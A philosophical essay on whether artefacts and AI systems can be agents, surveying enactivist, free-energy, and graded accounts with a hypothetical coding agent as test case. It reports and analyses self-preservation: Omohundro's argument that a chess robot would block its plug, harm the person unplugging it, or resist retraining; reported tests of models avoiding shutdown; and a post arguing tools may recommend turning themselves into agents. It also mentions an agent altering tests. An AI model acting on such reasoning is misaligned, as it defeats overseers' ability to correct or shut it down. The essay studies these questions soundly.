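Here p is the share of hammers with a comfortable handle, and p′ is their share in the next generation. For each existing hammer, makers produce w₁ new ones if its handle is comfortable and w₂ if it isn't. If w₁ is 1.2, w₂ is 1, and half the hammers start out comfortable, about 86% will be comfortable after ten generations. Comfortable hammers spread because users prefer them and makers copy them, without the hammers doing anything.

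The equation applies equally well to bacteria, so being good at getting copied can't be what makes a bacterium an agent. A supporter could count the developers, who plan ahead, as part of the lineage. But this is like treating a thermostat and its engineer as one system. The combination can plan, but we already knew that because the engineer can.

The obvious objection to calling a technology self-preserving is that its users and makers do all the selecting and repairing. A defender can answer that organisms depend on others too. Maize can't scatter its own seeds, because the kernels stay on the cob inside a husk, and it would probably die out if farmers stopped planting it. Farmers also did much of the selecting that produced it. Yet each maize plant builds its own roots and leaves from water, air and soil. It maintains itself even though it needs people to reproduce, whereas people have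 to both make and repair a hammer.

A virus is more like the hammer, because it has no metabolism and the cell it infects makes its parts. Soto and Sonnenschein think only cells have minimal agency. They exclude viruses because a virus can't act functionally by itself, even though it replicates by using a host. If they are right, getting others to make copies of you isn't enough for agency. Someone who thinks viruses are agents could still distinguish them from hammers, since making viruses harms the infected cell, while people make hammers because they find them useful.

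A computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, is harder to dismiss. The machines' owners don't want it and may be trying to delete it, so they aren't keeping it going for their own purposes. It still relies on them to power and repair the computers, as a virus relies on its host. An artefact can therefore spread without its users' consent, but a simple worm doesn't repair itself or make any of the hardware it runs on.

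### Staying on in order to play chess

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gives a different reason to expect machines to preserve themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argues that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is switched off.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose utility depends only on winning games of chess against good players. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that somebody will unplug it tonight for good. If it does nothing, it can expect 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 wins. If it can remove the danger by spending the time of ten wins on blocking access to the plug, it can expect 990, so it should block the plug. More generally, it has a reason to prevent a shutdown whenever

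c < p × V

where c is the cost of preventing it, p is the probability that it would otherwise happen, and V is the value of what the robot would lose. Omohundro says that such a robot might even kill the person trying to unplug it, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. Its designers could change the result by adding a penalty. In this example, a penalty worth more than 190 wins would stop it from blocking the plug.

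The argument applies only to a system that already pursues a goal, can predict how a shutdown would affect that goal, and chooses accordingly. Neither a hammer nor a vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger by a fixed rule does any of these things. The vacuum cleaner would keep returning even if nobody needed the floor cleaned again. An ordinary chess program does compare possible futures, but these are only board positions and don't include the program being shut down.

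*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) attributes the drives to "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", and describes them as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a critical blog post, instead takes Omohundro to be talking about AI systems of the kind we already had. That reading would make the claim too broad, as the chess program shows.

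The robot needs no metabolism or precarious parts for any of this. Enactivists explain an organism's goals by its need to keep existing, whereas Omohundro explains the robot's reason to keep existing by its goal. His argument applies even though somebody assigned the robot that goal.

Survival therefore matters to the robot only as a means. If it were certain that a better robot would replace it and win more games, the same calculation would favour letting itself be scrapped. Omohundro thinks it would usually still try to survive, because it would be surer of its own commitment to chess than of another robot's. He also expects it to resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. Some goals give a reason to survive only for a time. A torpedo that planned ahead would have reason to stay intact until it reached the ship, but no reason to survive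 the explosion.

### Building a machine that can come to harm

Omohundro regards self-preservation as a danger that designers should guard against, but the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio want to build it into machines. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they complain that people who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals don't say whose goals they mean. They propose that an intelligent machine should have its own goal of self-preservation, based on homeostasis, the process by which living things keep conditions such as body temperature within safe limits.

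Man and Damasio's design starts by "introducing vulnerability" (quoted in Nerdist) instead of adding armour. A robot with a soft skin full of sensors might notice a cut and repair it. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they think such a robot could discover its basic goals for itself. They would give it empathy to stop it from becoming a threat to people.

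To have a stake in its own survival, a machine must be vulnerable, but it must also regulate itself, and what it regulates must affect whether it can carry on. Vulnerability alone is not enough, since a soap bubble is more fragile than a bacterium but has no stake in surviving. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) criticises earlier systems because what they regulated did not affect their survival. Their designers had told them to keep an arbitrary number within limits and had labelled it "homeostatic", though nothing happened to the system if the number left those limits.

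Man and colleagues tried to do better with a neural network that classifies images of handwritten digits. At regular intervals, for example after every 100 digits, the network can "ingest" the digit it has just seen or reject it. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowers the network's learning rate, which determines how much it changes after each example, and ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raises the rate. The network first runs two simulated copies of itself over recent examples, one with the current rate and one with the altered rate. It ingests the digit if the copy with the altered rate is more accurate. Meanwhile, the researchers kept swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so images of a 0 might suddenly be labeled 9.

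When the labels never changed, a network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating one. When the researchers swapped labels 500 times in each pass through the data, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network continued to improve. A third network, whose learning rate varied at random, gave very uneven results.

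The experiment shows that adjusting the learning rate helps when the labels change quickly, but not that vulnerability helps. To show that, Man and colleagues would also have needed a network that could try different learning rates without depending on digits to change them, and such a network might well have done better. In their pseudocode, misreading a digit doesn't even have an unexpected effect. The learning rate changes according to the label the network assigns, so if the network mistakes a 9 for a 2, its learning rate goes down just as it predicted.

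The network's existence isn't at risk either. With a learning rate of zero, it would stop learning but would still exist, and it could go on classifying digits as well as before if the labels stayed the same. Man and colleagues say the object of the game is "simply to keep playing the game", but they also say they specify what the learner optimises, so self-regulation is a goal assigned to this network.

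An assigned goal can still become a system's own, as herding did for the collie. A soft robot would have a better claim than the network if it had to find material, build new skin and sensors from it, and use them to find more material. It would depend on its own success much as a bacterium does. If engineers supplied the new parts, it would be closer to the vacuum cleaner.

Soto and Sonnenschein doubt that an artefact could have agency of its own. They say that an AI system couldn't maintain itself or make its own hardware, and that organisms, unlike machines, come from earlier organisms and can't be separated from the materials they are made of. They also ask who would judge whether an artificial agent had succeeded, the agent or its creator. But if a robot had to make its own parts to keep existing, failure would end it whatever its creator thought. Someone who still denied that survival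 was the robot's own goal would have to explain why a similar need is enough to make survival a bacterium's own goal, and it isn't clear why having ancestors should make the difference.

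## Are AI systems agents or tools?

Most AI systems aren't agents by the enactivists' test, because they don't make or repair any part of themselves and they run on computers that people power and mend. Yet some now work for hours towards a goal and change their approach when it fails, which a bacterium does only in a very limited way. Several of philosophers' objections to AI agency were about chatbots that only answered questions, so we have to check which ones still apply.

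### From answering to acting

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each way a text might continue. In an example from van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), a model might give "A cat is" a 90% chance of continuing with "an animal" and a 10% chance of "cute". A chatbot picks one continuation, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

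To let a model act, developers put it inside a program that carries out certain commands the model writes. If the model writes a search command, the program runs the search and adds the results to the text, which the model then continues. Coscientist, a 2023 system, worked this way. When researchers asked it to perform a chemical reaction, it could search the web, calculate quantities, read the instructions for a heating device and run the experiment on laboratory equipment.

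Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, describes current AI agents as able to call tools, revise their plans, check their progress and continue until they judge a task complete. He adds that most still start only in response to an external trigger, such as a request or a schedule.

A coding agent is a better test of the accounts than a chatbot. Suppose a shop owner asks one to find out why her website sometimes charges customers twice. It reads the code, makes a change, runs a test, sees the test fail and tries something else. After four hours the tests pass and it stops.

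### Following orders

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack even basic agency, which they define as goal-directed action that responds to the environment. They start from Floridi and Sanders's criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. They describe ChatGPT, their main example of a language model, as responding mechanically to prompts and unable to learn from experience as it happens.

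Part of this objection does not apply to the coding agent, which acts many times without a new prompt and bases each action on the result of the last one. It is less clear whether it adapts, because the numbers inside the model stay the same throughout the job. But it also keeps a record of what it has tried, which it can use to avoid repeating a mistake, so it adapts only if we count this record as part of the agent.

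Formosa and colleagues also object that AI systems pursue objectives people gave them, whereas a bacterium pursues its own survival. This is true of the coding agent, whose goal the shop owner chose. But *E. coli* didn't choose the rule it swims by either. The difference is that the bacterium needs food, which is a fact about its metabolism and not about how flexibly it behaves.

For full autonomy, Formosa and colleagues require a system to set its own goals, have worthwhile options and be able to revise its values. They compare AI systems to people with an oppressive upbringing, because outsiders imposed the systems' "values" and the systems can't question them. But failing these conditions doesn't make something a mere tool, because people with such an upbringing are still agents, and so is a dog that can't revise its values.

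Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that picking a continuation at random isn't a choice. That seems right, since a model that writes "cute" one time in ten hasn't thereby chosen "cute". But a coding agent's claim to agency doesn't depend on chance, because it could still change its approach when a test failed even if we made the model always pick the likeliest continuation. Keshet also says that the meaning of a model's words comes from people, and that the model doesn't commit itself to what it writes. He is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, which bacteria and dogs also lack.

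*Can AI systems have free will?*, a 2026 paper, argues that if we accept Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of talking about AI systems as agents is good evidence that they really are agents. This is a reply to the objection that such talk is merely convenient. Usefulness alone is weak evidence, since it is also useful to say what a heart is for. But the shop owner gains more than a convenient summary by thinking that the coding agent is trying to make the tests pass. She can predict that it will try another change if the first one fails, and she has reason to check that it hasn't altered the tests instead.

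### Making oneself

Xabier Barandiaran, who helped write the 2009 definition of agency, has since applied its three conditions to language models. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) conclude that a language model fails two of them. It isn't an individual, because its own activity didn't produce it and doesn't even directly affect it, and it has no norms of its own, because it doesn't generate its goals. They conclude that it partly fails the remaining condition, because it isn't the origin and sustained source of its interaction with its environment.

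Barandiaran and Almendros discuss the extensions that turn language models into agent-like systems, as well as chatbots. But a coding agent still does better than a bare model on the third condition, because it decides when to run a test and what to look at next. It also does slightly better on the first, because what it writes affects what it does later, though it doesn't produce the model or the computer it runs on. It does no better than a bare model on the second condition.

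Barandiaran and Almendros don't think language models are ordinary tools. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful tasks without having a purpose of its own. They also think it can affect people's intentions more closely than earlier technologies did, producing what they call "midtended" agency. For example, a man writing a letter to his sister might accept a suggested ending before he has worked out what he wants to say. The letter is still his, but the suggestion helped form his intention as well as carry it out.

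Soto and Sonnenschein say that the apparent agency of machines reflects the agency of the people who made them. This is plausible for a clockwork duck but less helpful for the coding agent, which may find a fault that neither its developers nor the shop owner knew about. The developers' work explains why the agent can look for faults, but the agent still does the looking, just as a collie bred to herd still does the herding.

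### Learning by acting

Some supporters of the free energy principle also doubt that language models are agents. In 2024, Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues, including Friston, contrasted living things with AI systems that learn passively from data. A child learns what "heavy" means partly by trying to lift things, whereas a language model learns from sentences about lifting. They argued that passive training leaves out what an organism gets from acting on the world and sensing the results.

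This condition concerns a system's training history. A model trained only to predict text doesn't meet it. The coding agent may partly meet it, because developers can also train models by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks in which they act. But history affects what a system can do now only indirectly. A copy of a model that had learned by acting would behave the same way, even though the copy had never acted before.

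Wanja Wiese's objection, also from 2024, is about hardware. He was writing about consciousness, but his point could apply to agency too. In a brain, neurons affect one another directly. When a conventional computer simulates them, it stores their states in separate parts of its memory, which affect one another only through the processor. The computer therefore has a different causal structure from the brain it simulates, even when it calls tools for four hours.

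This difference seems less likely to matter for agency than for consciousness. If all the signals in a woman's brain passed through a central relay, and she still crossed the road to meet a friend, we would have no obvious reason to deny that she acted.

Kiverstein and colleagues are more hopeful about artificial agents. They propose that minimising expected free energy could serve as an agent's own norm, so that information would mean something to the agent and not only to its users. They also consider the objection that such a system might only model the relevant kind of autonomy, and that having it might require a material body. Some simulations only model a process, as a simulated storm makes nothing wet, but others carry it out, as a chess program really plays chess. Like the chess program, the coding agent really does perform its task, repairing the website. But it has no need for the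 website to work, and an enactivist would say that agency requires such a need.

### Accounts that allow some agency

Patrick Butlin defends a less demanding condition, which doesn't require metabolism. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning can be minimal agents because they learn through interaction to do well over a series of actions. On his view, those that also use a model of their environment to compare future actions can act for reasons. A model trained only to predict text doesn't qualify in this way, but a coding agent may if its developers rewarded it for completing long tasks. Butlin's condition therefore depends on both behaviour and training history.

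Leonard Dung prefers to describe agency along several dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effects on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. The coding agent does well on goal-directedness and directly affects the website. It plans over hours, though not over years.

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook rates a video recommendation system on eight dimensions of agency. The system scores high on pursuing its goal and on the way its parts work together, and fairly high on learning and flexibility. It scores lower on starting actions and coordinating them over time, and very low on reflecting on its goals and having a body. Crook concludes that modern AI systems are "neither traditional tools nor full-blown agents".

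Crook thinks this mixture is risky because people recognise agents mostly by features such as a body and self-propelled movement. Suppose a man wants to be asleep by eleven, and the recommender's goal is to keep him watching. He would be on his guard if a salesman stood by the bed trying to keep him awake. The recommender may be just as good at undermining his plans, but he is less likely to notice. This is a practical reason to pay attention to a system's goal-directedness even if we don't call it an agent.

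Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil prefer a threshold for agency. An agent must draw on what it has learned and done as an individual, be able to extend its repertoire of actions, and form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. Its actions must also change its surroundings and its history, which then affect what it does next. Their example is a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone and then tries to crack open other things.

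Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that Coscientist does not fit their model because it had only four modules, such as web search and control of laboratory equipment, and its memory reset after each experiment. They think a 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues came closer. Its characters, run by ChatGPT, lived in a small virtual town and kept a growing record of their experiences. When the researchers prompted one character to hold a Valentine's party, she invited nine others. Three of them invited more, and some who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say these characters fit their model within the simulation, but Park and colleagues compared them to animated Disney characters and denied that they had genuine agency.

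A system that combined Coscientist's tools with such a memory could meet the threshold in the real world. The coding agent probably meets it if it keeps what it learns for later jobs, writes new tools for itself and develops new goals from its experience. If it keeps nothing from the shop job after finishing, it resembles Coscientist.

The threshold would reverse the enactivists' conclusions. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest that single-celled organisms lack the relevant kind of autonomy, because their responses seem to depend on their species and not on what each cell has learned. A bacterium would fall below the threshold, while a character in a virtual town could meet it. This is a reasonable way to define an individual with its own history, but it is little help in judging whether anything matters to that individual.

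### A minimum from 2026

Dias Ferreira proposes that an agent must have at least some form of five things:

- standing commitments
- perception of its situation
- a way of judging what matters in that situation
- a choice of behaviour within limits
- feedback that lets it revise what it does

A system that lacks any of the five elements isn't an agent. A thermostat isn't one, because it doesn't judge what matters. The coding agent keeps to its goal, reads the code, chooses among permitted actions and learns from failed tests, but it's doubtful whether it judges what matters. The case that it does would be stronger if it noticed that a promising change might delete customers' records, and stopped to ask.

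An agent that acts only when told can still meet this minimum. To act unprompted, in Dias Ferreira's sense, it must also satisfy

λ > ϑ

where λ is how ready one of its commitments is to become behaviour, and ϑ is a threshold that depends on the context. Suppose an assistant's readiness to mention a clash in its user's diary is 0.6. It would consider what to do if the threshold was 0.5, but not if she was in an important meeting and the threshold was 0.8. Even above the threshold, it might decide to wait.

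Dias Ferreira treats whether something is an agent separately from whether it acts for somebody else, so an agent can also be a tool. The coding agent would be a "delegated" agent, because the shop owner authorised its task and can withdraw that authority. Dias Ferreira calls an agent autonomous if nobody holds such authority over it, wherever its goals came from. If the owner gave up her authority while the coding agent went on working, it would become autonomous without any change inside it. His proposal is theoretical, he reports no experiments, and he doesn't establish whether a system's goals are its own.

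The table shows how the coding agent fares.

| Account | Main systems discussed | Condition | What the condition concerns | Does the coding agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formosa and colleagues | Chatbots that answer prompts, and AI in general | Interacts, acts independently, adapts and pursues its own aims | Behaviour and the source of its goals | Partly: people set its aims |
| Keshet | Language models producing text | Its words have meaning of their own and express commitments | The source of meaning, and how outputs arise | Not on Keshet's view |
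| Barandiaran and Almendros | Language models, including extended ones | Produces itself, generates its norms and sustains its interactions | Physical make-up and organisation | Only part of the third |
| Soto and Sonnenschein | Machines in general | Is precarious, makes its own components and comes from earlier organisms | Physical make-up and ancestry | No |
| Pezzulo and colleagues | Passively trained AI | Learned by acting on the world | Training history | Partly, if it trained on tasks |
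| Wiese | Conventional computers | Has the right causal structure | Physical make-up | No, on ordinary hardware |
| Butlin | Reinforcement learning systems | Learned through interaction to do well over time | Behaviour and training history | Yes, if it trained that way |
| Dung | AI systems in general | Has degrees of five abilities | Mostly behaviour | To a considerable degree |
| Crook | Video recommender | Has degrees of eight properties | Behaviour and physical make-up | To some degree, but it has no body |
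| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | Tool-using systems of 2023 | Has its own history, an extendable repertoire and new goals | Behaviour and individual history | Perhaps, if it remembers earlier jobs |
| Dias Ferreira | AI agents of 2026 | Has all five elements, at least in part | How its behaviour is organised | Probably, if it judges what matters |

### Avoiding shutdown

Researchers have reported that some models acted to avoid shutdown in tests. Under *Against Coercion* (2026), this would count towards agency but wouldn't be enough on its own, because self-preservation is only the first of the paper's five criteria for a digital agent. The others are starting its own activity, keeping its beliefs and intentions over time, responding to reasons and having a stable personality.

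Enactivists would reply that such a model still doesn't make or repair itself. On Omohundro's argument, the behaviour is a means to an assigned goal. Soto and Sonnenschein would attribute the apparent agency to the model's makers, and Formosa and colleagues would look for its source in training and built-in objectives. Keshet would deny that the model had made a responsible choice.

If a model resisted being shut down, Pezzulo and colleagues would ask how it had learned to act. Wiese's point about hardware would be unaffected. Butlin would see the resistance as better evidence that the model acted for reasons if it had compared what would happen with and without a shutdown. Dung and Crook would add the resistance to the model's profile under goal-directedness. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would ask whether staying on was a new goal that had developed from the model's own history. Dias Ferreira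 could call the model a delegated agent that had exceeded its authority, provided it met his minimum requirements for agency.

### The tool view

Holtgrave, in *An Agent or a Tool?*, doubts that we need to call AI an agent when a person is also involved. He imagines a painter with a robot that carries out her instructions. The results surprise her at first, but she gradually learns what each instruction produces. Visitors to the gallery may say that the robot made the painting, whereas she regards it as a brush she has mastered. Holtgrave thinks we see an agent in such cases only because we don't know how to use the tool. Similarly, if a woman burns her hair trying to dry it with a toaster, the toaster's agency is a poor explanation of the accident.

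He answers two objections. The user doesn't need to know everything that happens inside an AI system, just as a photographer can master a camera without understanding its physics. Unpredictable results don't require a second agent either, since a person can deliberately leave something to chance by throwing dice.

The argument works for the toaster but not for a sheepdog. An experienced shepherd knows which whistle sends the dog left and can predict how it will behave on a steep hill, but her skill doesn't make the dog less of an agent. So knowing how to use something well can't show that it isn't an agent. The coding agent also takes many steps that the shop owner didn't choose, even if she is good at giving it instructions.

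Holtgrave's account of what makes something a tool, which he takes from Martin Heidegger, is more convincing. A hammer is for driving nails because there are nails, boards and walls, and it would stop being a tool for this if nobody used nails. AI is similarly a tool because of its place among the things people use for some purpose. But a tool in this sense can also be an agent. Holtgrave gives the example of a labourer on a building site, who can be both, and allows that AI might be both in some weaker sense.

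Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, rejects the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan holds that an agent must act with forethought and intention, regulate its actions and reflect on itself. Margaryan also wants people to remain in control, and worries that talk of collaborating with AI puts people and machines on the same level. This is a reasonable worry about responsibility, but a definition that requires self-reflection would also exclude many animals, and a shepherd can work with a dog without thinking they have the same status.

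### Would a tool stay a tool?

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could avoid some of the dangers of advanced AI by building tools instead of agents. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to you but doesn't drive the car. A more powerful tool could likewise recommend a plan and leave people to decide whether to follow it.

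*Tools want to become agents*, a later online post, argues that this might not last. If we ask a tool for the best plan that uses the resources we have, those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most useful one. For many goals, the best plan would therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. If a company asks how to get its customers to pay sooner, the tool might advise letting the AI send the reminders and negotiate with late payers. The plan could create an agent without this being stated openly, and it could have the same effect if people just got used to following the tool's advice.

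One commenter replied that a tool does nothing by default, and that if we tell it to do a finite task and stop, it would disobey us by creating an agent that carried on. The answer was that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, even if the plan would turn it into an agent. The commenter objected that Google Maps doesn't send you to Timbuktu when you ask the way to Tunbridge Wells. It doesn't, but it searches only for routes, and a route can't include changes to Google Maps. The argument applies only to a tool that searches a much wider range of plans, including plans for using or changing itself.

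Even then, the title is misleading, because a system can rank a plan highly without wanting anything. Somebody also has to carry out the plan. If the company's staff read the advice and refuse to follow it, the system is still a tool, unless it has misled them about what the plan would do.

Another commenter asked how to stop people from gradually making a tool more like an agent when each step seems like a good idea. This describes what has happened since more accurately than the original argument does. Developers connected language models to search engines, let them run code and then let them work for hours. They took each step because people found it useful, and they didn't need a chatbot to recommend it.
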